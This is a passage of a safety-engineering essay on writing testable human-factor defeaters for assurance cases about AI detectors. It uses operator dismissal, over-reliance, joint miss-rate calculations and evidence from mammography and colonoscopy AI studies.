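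The paper traces the second of these forward to its consequences and back to two possible causes. The controller has to decide with a recommendation that makes no sense, so the AI gives no benefit on this occasion. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the AI without trying to understand it, which is disuse. The controller may instead accept the sequence without understanding it, which is misuse. The cause may be that the traffic is at the edge of what the AI was designed for, which is a robustness problem, or that the AI is changing the sequence in response to trivial changes in its input, which is a stability problem.

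One fault can lead to opposite human failures, so it is risky to correct either alone. A training course that urges controllers to have more faith in the AI would reduce disuse but encourage misuse. Larwood and colleagues suggest calibrating trust, making the output easier to understand and watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept it. Watching for these patterns would require figures for each controller, because if half of them reject everything and half accept everything, the average looks normal.

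The method needs some care with a detector like MDA's. The landing system always displays a recommendation, but a detector that finds nothing may send no message, which leaves no arrow on the diagram to examine. Analysts would have to draw the absence of a message as an exchange, or they could overlook complacency. They would also have to consider many passes around the loops, since neither desensitisation nor deskilling appears in a single pass. Larwood and colleagues consider repetition when they explain disuse, but their list has no entry for it, and they name time-dependency as a possible addition.

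### Causes outside the exchange

Larwood and colleagues do not intend their method to replace conventional human-factors or safety engineering, and the incident that inspired their example, which involved no AI, shows why it could not. In *Boeing 787-8, G-TUIB* (2025), Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes how an airliner with 301 people aboard declared a fuel emergency at Birmingham in December 2023. A busy controller put another aircraft ahead of it, and it landed with 1,250 kg of fuel, below its final reserve of 1,911 kg.

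The detour used only about 400 kg of fuel, so even with a better landing sequence the aircraft would have landed with roughly 1,650 kg, still below the reserve. The other causes came earlier and would not appear on a diagram of one controller and one display. Controllers at East Midlands Airport had turned the aircraft away because they had consulted the wrong unit about capacity, and they learned five minutes later that the airport could take a Boeing 787. Airlines also try not to carry spare fuel, since its weight makes the aircraft burn more. The crew had added enough for about 15 minutes and had room for much more.

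Staffing decisions can be just as hard to see. On the night of the Washington collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes. About 90 seconds before the impact, he had 12 aircraft on his frequency, five of which a separate helicopter controller would have taken. The NTSB found that the tower had enough staff and that the supervisor could have split the two positions. It also found no guidance on when controllers should ask for relief. The controller who received the conflict alert was therefore probably overloaded, because the supervisor, who took no part in the exchange, had chosen to keep the positions combined.

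Incentives can produce behaviour that looks like misplaced trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour but preferred to use them because doing so made their decisions less risky for themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this, or errors caused by an unreasonable workload, as automation bias. A telemetry operator who must write a report after overruling the detector, but not after agreeing with it, would have a similar incentive, and training that operator to be more sceptical would change little. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is formally in the loop but lacks the time, expertise, authority or incentive to do the job.

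Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established hazard analysis method, can cover more of these causes. It looks for unsafe interactions between parts that may each be working correctly, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that it covers organisational and operational factors as well as human and technical ones. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes what analysts using STPA commonly check for a human operator: missing or late feedback, a wrong understanding of how the system behaves, and faulty procedures or instructions. For the robot arm, a team could include the shift manager in the analysis and ask what happens if the manager gives one operator twice as much telemetry to watch, or presses for a manoeuvre to finish on schedule while an alert is still unexplained.

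## What should a human-factor defeater say?

A safety team can use a list of possible human failures only after someone restates each one as a doubt about a particular part of the argument, precisely enough for evidence to confirm or refute it. Published examples are often too short for that. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) collects defeaters from six safety arguments and sorts them into seven categories. It places human errors, such as misreading the system's behaviour or failing to follow a procedure, among the contextual defeaters, which concern the conditions in which people use the system. Its sample human error concerns a small drone whose battery has to last for the whole mission: "the pilot miscalculates the time of the mission". This identifies a person and a task but not how large an error would matter. A pilot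 who is wrong by ten seconds does no harm, so a reviewer who found a miscalculation would not know whether it was a problem.

A year later, in *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complained more bluntly that several defeaters in the literature are basically of the form "Unless it doesn't work." They want authors to explain how the failure might happen, what its effects would be and how much priority it deserves.

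### From a vague worry to a testable node

A testable node about people needs to state who fails, in which task, through what mechanism, under what conditions, with what effect on the claim, and how often this can happen before the claim fails. Suppose a reviewer writes "unless operators ignore alerts" to challenge the claim that the robot arm's operators respond to true detections. Every operator will ignore an alert at some point, and ignoring a false one is often harmless, so almost any finding would be consistent with this doubt.

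Adding the people and the task to the defeater gives "unless ground operators ignore true detections while they monitor a manoeuvre". A trial on the engineers who built the detector is of little use here, because they know which alerts to expect. A study of ground operators who review yesterday's data at leisure is also of little use, because they aren't monitoring a manoeuvre.

"Ignore" is still ambiguous. Operators may not hear the alert, may be too busy to deal with it, or may think it is probably false. The author therefore adds that operators clear true detections without opening the telemetry behind them because most earlier alerts were false. This mechanism affects the remedy, since a louder alarm would help operators who did not hear the alert but not those who doubt it.

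Stating the mechanism also gives anyone answering the doubt something to dispute. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against chains of defeaters in which each one merely denies the one before. If the doubt is that operators don't respond, and the reply is only that they do, the reply just repeats the original claim. A reply to the more specific node can cite logs showing that operators nearly always open the telemetry.

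The defeater should next include a condition, such as "on shifts with more than five false alarms". A trial with one false alarm per shift then cannot be used to answer it. Gohar and colleagues cite John Rushby's argument that nobody can falsify a challenge that has no defined scope. A sceptic could always reply that the operators would do worse somewhere else, however well they did in a trial.

With the effect and the tolerable rate, the node is complete:

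> Unless, on shifts with more than five false alarms, ground operators monitoring a manoeuvre clear true detections without opening the telemetry behind them, because most earlier alerts were false, so that over six months more than 5 per cent of true detections on those shifts get no response within two minutes.

The figures here are illustrative. Whoever writes a defeater has to state its effect on the target because Assurance 2.0 leaves people to judge whether the defeater is relevant, and its software treats every defeater as relevant. Without that statement, a true but irrelevant complaint, such as that operators dislike the alert sound, could prevent the whole case from closing.

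Without a tolerable dismissal rate, a single dismissal would confirm the doubt, and no trial could be long enough to refute it. The safety team has to work out the rate from the risk reduction that the case needs, and set the period over which to measure it. Diemert describes indicators, which are live measurements attached to an argument, and draws on work by Denney and Pai that gives each indicator a metric, a threshold and a period of exposure. In one example, the metric is a count of near misses on the road that gives more weight to pedestrians and cyclists, and it should not exceed 10 units in 30 days. The period matters for the arm's operators because true detections are rare, and on a shift with only one, a single dismissal gives a rate of 100 per cent.

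"Unless operators trust the AI too much" needs a different kind of repair, because trust is an attitude. An operator may trust the AI completely and still check everything because the procedure requires it. The author could rewrite the node in four steps:

1. Replace the attitude with behaviour: "unless operators skip checks when the AI raises no alert".
2. Add the people and the task: "unless ground operators skip parts of their manual telemetry review before a manoeuvre when the AI has raised no alert".
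3. Add the mechanism and the conditions: "because they take its silence as sufficient, after three months or more without a known miss".
4. Add the effect and the rate: "so that the share they find of the anomalies it misses is more than 5 percentage points lower than it is for operators who work without the AI".

The last step compares two groups because the AI has to improve on the system without it. Operators who overlook 40 per cent of subtle anomalies with the AI may have overlooked the same share before they had it.

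A more precise node is also narrower, so a team can answer it and leave part of the original worry unaddressed. The rewritten node about trust covers operators who do not look at the telemetry, but not those who look, see signs of a fault and defer to the AI anyway. Similarly, the node about ignored alerts does not cover shifts with four false alarms. Diemert allows several specific defeaters to support a broader one, just as narrower claims support a top claim. The team could therefore keep "unless operators over-rely on the AI" as a parent and put a testable node for each mechanism beneath it. If a trial then answers one of the narrow doubts, the others stay visibly open.

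### What the published wording leaves open

The desensitisation defeater that Casey and colleagues published is much better than either of the vague nodes because it identifies the operator, a mechanism (desensitisation to the AI's reports) and a cause ("a high rate of false positives").

A test team would still not know how high a rate is too high, or even which rate to use. In the earlier telemetry example, the detector raised false alarms on 5 per cent of normal stretches, but 73 per cent of its alerts were false. Engineers usually mean the 5 per cent by "false-positive rate", but the operator's experience is closer to the 73 per cent. A project team could report the lower figure and call it acceptable without resolving the doubt.

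The wording also does not specify what a desensitised operator does. The operator might clear the alert unread, or might only take ten seconds longer to open the telemetry, which may be harmless. The wording also sets no limit beyond which the claim about true positives fails. If a trial found slower responses after many false alarms, it would confirm that desensitisation exists, but the team would still have to decide whether it defeats the claim. The short wording works well as a title if the team records the missing parts somewhere.

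### How the target changes the meaning

The same worry about dismissal can attack a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, and each needs a different answer. It is a rebutting defeater when it attacks the claim "operators respond to alerts". Goodenough and colleagues give such defeaters the form "R, so claim C is false", and allow no exceptions. A few dismissals do not clearly make "operators respond to alerts" false, so both the claim and the defeater need a number. If the claim is that operators respond to at least 95 per cent of true detections within two minutes, a dismissal rate above 5 per cent contradicts it.

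The argument may also infer safe operation directly from the detector's high recall. Dismissal of its warnings undercuts this inference. The recall figure remains correct, and the operation may still be safe, perhaps because operators act on warnings from the rule-based software, which catches the same anomalies. But recall alone no longer justifies the conclusion, and more tests of the detector cannot help. The team has to add a claim about how operators respond, or show that something else protects the arm when they do not.

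Suppose, finally, that the evidence is a simulator trial in which operators responded to 98 per cent of true detections. Goodenough and colleagues list typical doubts about software tests that apply equally to trials with people. The method for judging success may be wrong, for example if the testers counted any click as a response. The results may not apply to the current system if the display has changed since the trial. The trial may also have covered less than its report states. Any of these would undermine the evidence without showing that operators dismiss alerts in service.

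Whether a doubt undermines the evidence or undercuts the inference from it can depend on how the evidence is worded. If the trial included very few false alarms, the statement "operators responded to 98 per cent of true detections in the trial" is still true, and the doubt undercuts the inference from the trial to real operations. If the evidence node instead states that they responded to 98 per cent "under operational conditions", the shortage of false alarms makes the statement false, so the doubt undermines it. The first wording is better because it separates what the trial found from what the team infers from it.

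### One doubt that affects several branches

Desensitisation most obviously threatens the branch of the argument about true positives. It may also weaken the claim that rule-based checks still protect the arm when the AI misses something. Both sets of results appear on one display, and an operator who has learned to discount the AI's alerts may start to discount the rule-based ones. Desensitisation also casts doubt on any response trial whose participants had not yet experienced many false alarms.

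A tree diagram hides connections between evidence in different branches. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a project that found, after issuing its safety case, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, but the tree did not link evidence across branches. The paper proposes annotating each item of evidence with details such as who produced it, who approved it, when, and with what equipment, so that a program can search for shared weaknesses.

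Hobbs and colleagues tried this on an example safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. The program flagged a 29-page verification report because its reviewer had approved it less than three hours after receiving it. The same reviewer had approved almost all the verification reports, and casting doubt on all of these approvals reduced the calculated confidence in the top claim by 67.68 per cent. The decimals mean little, since the calculation starts from people's rough estimates, which Hobbs and colleagues treat as starting points for comparison. But the result shows that one person's haste could weaken many branches that look independent. They found it tedious to add the annotations by hand, and suggest that a real project could take them from its document-control system.

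The robot arm project could apply the same idea to its operators by tagging each item of evidence about people with the operator group, the display version and the number of false alarms per shift. If the software team later doubled the false alarms, a search would find every result that depended on the old number. The project team should write the desensitisation defeater once, attach it where its effect is most direct and list the other nodes it affects, because separate copies would soon differ. The tolerable rate may still have to vary between branches, since a dismissed alert matters less where another safeguard exists.

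### Hazards, assumptions and requirements

Safety engineers already write down many statements about what operators might do wrong, and a defeater can look like another of them. Bloomfield and colleagues write that "a defeater for an argument is like a hazard to a system". The table shows one operator risk in four forms.

| Form | The risk that operators dismiss a correct alert |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The arm keeps moving with a failing joint after an operator has dismissed the alert about it. |
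| Assumption | Operators examine the telemetry behind every alert before they clear it. |
| Requirement | The display shall keep an alert active until the operator has opened the telemetry behind it. |
| Defeater | Unless operators dismiss more than 5 per cent of true detections because most earlier alerts were false. |

A hazard is a dangerous situation that exists whether or not anybody has written a safety case. Gohar and colleagues explain that fault tree analysis identifies the events that lead to a hazard, and failure modes, effects and criticality analysis evaluates the consequences of failures, whereas defeaters target weaknesses in the argument. If MDA stopped claiming that operators respond to alerts and relied on an automatic stop instead, the defeater in the table would no longer apply, although operators could still dismiss alerts. "But the simulator trial used an older display"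 is a defeater and not a hazard, because an old trial cannot damage the arm.

Hazards and defeaters overlap. Goodenough gives the presence of a hazard as an example of a rebutting defeater, because it would contradict a claim that the system is safe. Searching for defeaters can also reveal hazards that the engineers missed.

Human attention is uncertain enough that writing a defeater about it is usually more honest than writing an assumption. In Assurance 2.0, a designated assumption needs a justification but no argument beneath it, and is then treated as true. If a defeater has no argument beneath it, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported. A team that writes "operators examine every alert" as an assumption can therefore close its case, while a team that writes the same point as a doubt has to investigate it or openly accept the risk.

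A requirement states what the designers must provide. Gohar and colleagues pair the requirement that a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight with the defeater "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated." An uncalibrated monitor could make the drone appear to meet the requirement when it does not. In the robot arm example, the display could meet its requirement even if operators open the telemetry, glance at it and clear the alert. Meeting the requirement is evidence against the defeater but does not refute it. If a doubt proves justified, the team may write a new requirement.

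### Recording the details on a card

A node with all six parts is too long for most diagrams, and it still leaves out who raised the doubt and what anyone has done about it. Gohar and colleagues propose to record this on a Defeater Card, a structured form that accompanies the diagram. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation and arranged them under six questions:

- **What?** The nodes the doubt affects, a description of it, and where it came from.
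- **Why?** The reasons for it, the assumptions behind it, and how serious it is.
- **Who?** The people or software tools that identified and reviewed it, and their expertise.
- **When?** What triggers the problem, how often, and at which stage of the system's life.
- **Where?** The component and the operating conditions.
- **How?** The mitigation and monitoring, how reliable they are, their limits, and the remaining risk.

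One of the two worked examples concerns a drone that combines several sensors to detect and avoid other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, the drone can alternate between "avoid" and "ignore". The card gives a frequency, 15 per cent of 100 test missions, and a mitigation, which keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. Because the card lists both glare and radar clutter as causes, reviewers can see that the mitigation deals only with glare. A defeater that read only "Unless the sensors fail" would have given them no cause or mitigation to check.

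The other example concerns a molecular circuit made of DNA, so neither example applies the format to an operator's behaviour. "Who?" refers to the people who examined the doubt, so the operators who might fail belong in the description. The author also has to state there how often the problem may occur before the claim fails, because "Frequency" records only how often it does occur and no other field covers the limit.

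The card below is an invented example for dismissal. Its details do not come from the MDA project.

| Field | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Metadata | HF-07; dismissal; contextual defeater (human error); version 1.0; March 2026; open |
| What? | **Affected claim:** operators respond to at least 95 per cent of true detections within two minutes. **Also affected:** the step from recall to lower risk; the claim about rule-based alerts. **Description:** on shifts with more than five false alarms, ground operators clear true detections without opening the telemetry, because most earlier alerts were false. The claim fails if more than 5 per cent of true detections on such shifts get no response within two minutes, measured over six months. **Source:** operators' comments at a design workshop; no incident so far. |
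| Why? | High recall lowers risk only if operators act on the alerts. **Assumption:** operators judge a new alert by how often earlier ones were false. **Severity:** high. **Likelihood:** unknown. |
| Who? | A human-factors specialist, two ground operators and the software test lead; no automated tools. |
| When? | **Trigger:** more than five false alarms in a shift. **Frequency:** depends on the false-alarm rate. **Stage:** operation. |
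| Where? | The alert panel of the ground display, during live manoeuvres with one operator on duty. |
| How? | **Mitigation:** the display groups repeated alerts and keeps each group active until the operator opens the telemetry. **Monitoring:** a monthly review of cleared alerts. **Reliability:** unknown until a simulator trial takes place. **Limitation:** operators may open the telemetry without reading it. **Residual risk:** undecided. |

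The mitigation row records that nobody has tested the proposed design change, so readers won't mistake a plausible change for an answer. The specialists can also investigate the assumption under "Why?". If operators judge alerts by their most recent false alarm rather than by the overall share of false alarms, a lower false-alarm rate may help less than the team expects.

Completing such a card for every node would take a lot of time, and Gohar and colleagues have not yet studied how practitioners use the cards. A team could also fill its cards with easy doubts and leave out the serious ones. Gohar and colleagues recommend starting with safety cases that change often and have separate development and maintenance teams, since the person who updates a card in those cases is rarely the person who wrote it. The robot arm may well fit that description, because whoever adjusts the detector's alert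 threshold some years from now may never have met the operators whose comments prompted the doubt.

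## How far can operators' responses cancel the benefit of a good detector?

The example defeater about dismissal allowed operators to leave 5 per cent of true detections without a response, but that figure was only illustrative. A safety team can work out a real limit by comparing two miss rates: the share of anomalies that get past the operator and the detector together, and the share that got past the operator before there was a detector. The comparison needs four probabilities:

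- *r* is the detector's recall.
- *d* is the chance that the operator dismisses a true detection, which here includes responding too late.
- *m* is the chance that the operator misses an anomaly when the detector is silent.
- *m*₀ is the chance that the operator misses an anomaly when working without the detector.

An anomaly can get through in two ways. Either the detector raises an alert and the operator dismisses it, which has probability *r* × *d*, or the detector is silent and the operator misses the anomaly too, which has probability (1 − *r*) × *m*. Both cannot happen to the same anomaly, so the probabilities add up:

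Joint miss rate = *r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *m*

The detector reduces misses only if this sum is below *m*₀. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses the same equation with different symbols. In that paper, the operator reads mammograms and the detector is a program that marks areas for the operator to examine. For the robot arm, *m*₀ would have to describe the rule-based checks and the operators together, because the claimed net reduction in risk is a comparison between whole systems.

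### A worked example

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.95 and its operators miss 10 per cent of anomalies without it. Multiplying the two miss rates, 0.05 and 0.10, gives a combined miss rate of 0.005, a twentyfold improvement over the operators alone. This calculation is valid only if operators never dismiss a correct alert and find the anomalies the detector misses as often as they find any others.

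Suppose instead that the operators dismiss 5 per cent of true detections and miss half of the anomalies the detector misses. Out of 10,000 anomalies, the detector raises an alert for 9,500, of which the operators dismiss 475. They also miss 250 of the other 500. In total they miss 725, a joint miss rate of 0.0725, compared with 1,000 without the detector. The detector therefore removes only about a quarter of the misses.

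If the operators then almost stop looking for themselves, so that *m* rises from 0.50 to 0.90, the joint rate becomes 0.0925, which is still slightly better than having no detector. If *m* stays at 0.50 and *d* rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the joint rate is 0.12, which is worse than having no detector. A small increase in dismissal raises the joint rate more than a large increase in over-reliance because the detector catches 19 anomalies for every one it misses.

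The break-even dismissal rate is the value of *d* at which the joint miss rate equals *m*₀. Rearranging the equation gives:

Break-even *d* = (*m*₀ − (1 − *r*) × *m*) / *r*

With *r* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.50, this is 0.075 / 0.95, or about 7.9 per cent. The table shows how the limit changes with *m* and the detector's recall when *m*₀ is 0.10.

| Operators' miss rate when the detector is silent (*m*) | Break-even *d* if *r* = 0.95 | Break-even *d* if *r* = 0.80 |
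|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.30 | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.50 | 7.9% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 5.8% | None |

With a recall of 0.80, over-reliance matters much more. If operators miss half of the anomalies this detector does not flag, they miss 10 per cent of all anomalies, the same share as without the detector, so dismissing any true detections would make the result worse than having no detector. If they miss 90 per cent of the unflagged anomalies, the detector does harm even if they respond to every alert. With a recall of 0.95 and a dismissal rate of 5 per cent, by contrast, operators who never looked at the telemetry without an alert would still miss slightly fewer anomalies (9.75 per cent) than they did before.

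Breaking even is also a low standard. If the safety case claims that the detector halves the number of missed anomalies, the joint rate must be no more than 0.05. With *r* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.50, operators can dismiss at most 2.6 per cent of true detections. The 5 per cent in the example defeater would be low enough to break even but too high to support this claim.

Better recall has a limited effect. Strigini and colleagues rearrange their equation for the joint miss rate into a form equivalent to *d* + (1 − *r*) × (*m* − *d*). A more sensitive detector shrinks the second term, but even a perfect one leaves a joint miss rate of *d*. If operators missed only 10 per cent of anomalies without the detector and dismiss 12 per cent of its true detections, they would miss more anomalies with it than without it, even at perfect recall.

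The equation covers only misses. Operators who stopped the arm at every small fluctuation in the telemetry would miss almost nothing, but they would be useless because so many of their stops would be unnecessary. A fair comparison must therefore also include the rate of unnecessary interventions with and without the detector, for which Strigini and colleagues use an equation of the same form.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, analyse both kinds of error together. They score a person or an alerting system by how well it separates signals from noise, measured in standard deviations. A person and an alerting system that each score 1 can together reach at most about 1.3. If the system scores 2 and the person still scores 1, the maximum is about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. Reaching these maximums requires the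 person to give the alerts exactly the right weight. People who trust a weak system too much can do worse than they would alone, and people who trust a strong one too little do worse than the system would alone. Even the maximums may be too optimistic, because Meyer and Kuchar assume that the person's information and the system's are uncorrelated.

### Hard cases are often hard for both

Combining a detector's recall from a software test with operators' miss rate from a separate study of people working alone can badly mislead a project team, as a British trial of a mammogram-marking program shows. Fifty readers examined films from 60 patients with cancer and 120 without, once with the program's marks and once without them. The program correctly marked 45 of the 60 cancers, a recall of 0.75. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) reanalysed the results in *The use of Computer Aided Detection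 tools in screening mammography* and calculated how often the readers missed the cancers the program had marked and those it had not.

| | Cancers the program marked | Cancers the program missed | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers without the program | 14.0% | 57.1% | 24.7% |
| Readers with the program | 12.4% | 59.4% | 24.2% |

In the model's terms, *d* was 0.124, *m* was 0.594 and *m*₀ was 0.247. *m* was more than twice *m*₀ mostly because the cancers that the program missed were difficult for people too, rather than because the readers relied on the program too much. The same readers missed 57.1 per cent of those cancers when they read without the program.

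When readers made different decisions with and without the program about cancers it missed, they did worse with it 89 times and better 73 times. For cancers it marked, they did better with it 147 times and worse 113 times. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and the trial found no significant change in the overall share of cancers detected.

The program and an unaided reader both missed 14.3 per cent of the cancers, compared with about 6.2 per cent (0.25 × 0.247) if their errors had been independent. Alberdi and colleagues treat 14.3 per cent as the lowest miss rate possible with the program, assuming readers acted on every correct mark and still found everything they had found alone. Readers using the program actually missed 24.2 per cent. A team that assumed independence would have expected an improvement of 18.5 percentage points. The overlap in which cancers were difficult removed about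 8 of these points, and the way readers used the program removed nearly all the rest.

Strigini and colleagues describe the overlap with a covariance, which is positive when cases that are hard for the machine also tend to be hard for people, and negative when the machine does well where people do badly. A detector with this latter kind of diversity could be more useful than one with higher recall. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) found little sign of such diversity in their later analysis of the trial, *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. The program marked 82 per cent of the cancers that most unaided readers found, but only 27 per cent of the others. Newer systems may have the same weakness. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists made more mistakes on examinations that an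 AI model was uncertain about.

Developers can therefore waste effort by improving the wrong part of a detector. Strigini and colleagues give an example with invented but realistic figures, in which 90 per cent of cancers are easy to detect and 10 per cent are difficult. Readers using the program miss 18.9 per cent of all the cancers. Cutting the program's misses on easy cancers tenfold reduces this only to 18.7 per cent, because readers usually find those cancers anyway. The same cut on difficult cancers reduces it to 17.1 per cent. For the robot arm, a team could sort test anomalies by how often operators find them unaided, and concentrate on the detector's recall for those they usually miss.

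### The detector changes how people look

Testing people and the detector on the same anomalies is not enough if the people work without the detector, because it can change how they search and decide. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues used a set of films with unusually many cancers that the program had missed. On films the program had not marked, readers using it found 33 per cent of the cancers, while a separate group without it found 54 per cent. The researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the difficulty of the films alone cannot explain it, since both groups saw the same ones.

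*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how readers can produce the same result without becoming lazy, sometimes by responding rationally. For example, a screening service can recall only a limited number of patients for further tests. If the program's marks lead to more recalls, readers may compensate by requiring stronger evidence before they recall a patient with unmarked films. They then miss more of the cancers that the program misses, even though they search as carefully as before. Making readers record a provisional decision before they see the marks might improve a hurried search, but it would not necessarily correct this change in their standards, and the extra step could put them under more time pressure.

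The effect can also differ from person to person. Povyakalo and colleagues estimated that the program helped the 44 less discriminating readers find 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, but that the six most discriminating readers found 14.5 points fewer of the harder ones when using it. The second figure may well be exaggerated, because the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data and the group had only six readers. The result is still a good reason to check individual operators and types of anomaly as well as the average. If a detector helps operators find many minor faults but makes them miss a few dangerous ones, the joint miss rate can fall while the expected harm rises.

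### Are operators components with fixed error rates?

Many human-factors specialists would object to representing an operator by two probabilities. Simon French of Manchester Business School recounts that human reliability analysis, which began in the 1960s, at first treated people like any other component. Analysts gave each possible error a probability and traced its consequences through a fault tree. In *Human Reliability Assessment in Context*, Hollnagel (2005) argues from accident studies that failures depend on the context in which people act, so analysts should study how that context varies instead of looking for a "human error probability".

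The objection is serious for anyone who uses the model to make predictions. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.90, operators dismiss 4 per cent of its true detections, and *m* is 0.50. The joint miss rate is 0.086. The software team then makes the detector more sensitive, which raises its recall to 0.95 but also produces more false alarms. If operators still dismissed 4 per cent of true detections, the joint miss rate would fall to 0.063. But if the extra false alarms lead them to dismiss 8 per cent, it rises to 0.101, and the change that improved recall has made a useful detector slightly harmful.

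Strigini and colleagues accept that a large change to the machine can change people's behaviour. But they argue that realistic trials may be infeasible, and that a model at least lets analysts include what researchers already know about how people adapt. Their argument reasonably supports using the model for a rough forecast, but a safety claim that depends on the forecast being right needs more support.

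The break-even calculation is easier to defend because it does not predict what operators will do. It gives the highest dismissal rate at which the detector still helps, given the other three quantities, and this arithmetic holds whether the operators are bored, overworked or well trained. The team still has to measure how operators behave. Hollnagel's argument is a good reason to do so under several conditions, such as a quiet shift and a busy one, and to compare each measured dismissal rate with the limit calculated for that condition.

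The team should measure the baseline, *m*₀, before the detector enters service, using the kinds of anomaly and the workload that operators will have afterwards. If the team instead measures it by switching the detector off after several years of use, operators may do badly because they are out of practice. This would raise the break-even limit and make the detector look more useful than it is.

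## What evidence can answer the doubt that operators over-rely on the detector?

The joint miss rate depends partly on how many anomalies operators overlook while the detector is silent, and no test of the detector alone can supply that number. The over-reliance defeater in the robot arm example is about the same number:

The doubt is that, once the AI has gone three months or more without a known miss, ground operators skip parts of their manual telemetry review before a manoeuvre when it has raised no alert, because they treat the lack of an alert as sufficient. The share they find of the anomalies the AI misses would then be more than 5 percentage points lower than the share found by operators who work without the AI.

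A team answers this node with the counterclaim that operators who have the detector find almost as many of the anomalies it misses as operators who work without it. Good evidence has to come from people using the detector when something is wrong and it has raised no alert. It also needs a comparison group who face the same anomalies without a detector.

### Experiments with wrong prompts

The 2004 mammogram experiment by Alberdi and colleagues came close to this design. On films the marking program had left unmarked, readers who used the program did 21 percentage points worse than readers who didn't. That gap would confirm the doubt under a 5-point limit if the researchers had randomly assigned readers to the two groups.

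Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists mammograms with erroneous recommendations from decision-support software, so their study tested wrong advice rather than missed alerts. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, accuracy fell among radiologists at every level of experience, and the less experienced were more likely to follow the software. But experience is not a dependable safeguard. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission, which are the errors that matter when a detector fails to raise an alert.

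A 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues shows why the comparison group is worth including. Pilots in a simulator dealt with an engine fire, and an automated checklist advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of those pilots did so, even though cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. Without this comparison, a reader might have blamed the automation for all of the errors, including those that pilots make anyway in an emergency.

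A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, found that automation bias also affects people with a single task, such as looking for cancer on scans. Researchers had previously thought of it mainly as a problem for people doing several things at once. A safety team therefore can't dismiss the node because its operators have only one task.

### Work with the AI switched off

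Several recent studies examine a related risk, that people who regularly use a detector become worse at the task without it. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021, after which it was on or off depending on the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after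 it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

On days with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 examinations. That was no better than the rate before the AI was introduced, but anyone who looked only at the later period would have credited the AI with a gain of about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials arose this way, because the doctors in those trials may have become worse at working unaided.

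The study has serious weaknesses, most of which its authors list. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the two groups of patients may have differed. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but other differences could have contributed. Nobody had recorded how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the growths that doctors missed may mostly have been less serious ones. In a later reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors called the work "hypothesis-generating". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way.

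A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

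| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the beginning. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI much, since it made no measurable difference to what they found.

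The trial was also too small to settle the matter. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so it does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each group to detect a change from 30 to 35 per cent, but the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives almost 1,400. In the last phase, three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer.

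Even a perfect study of this type would answer only part of the doubt. The doctors knew when the AI was off, so they knew that nothing would mark a polyp for them. When a running detector misses something, the operator does not know it has, and may look less carefully than they would without a detector. Eye-tracking comes closer to testing this situation. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image while the AI was running.

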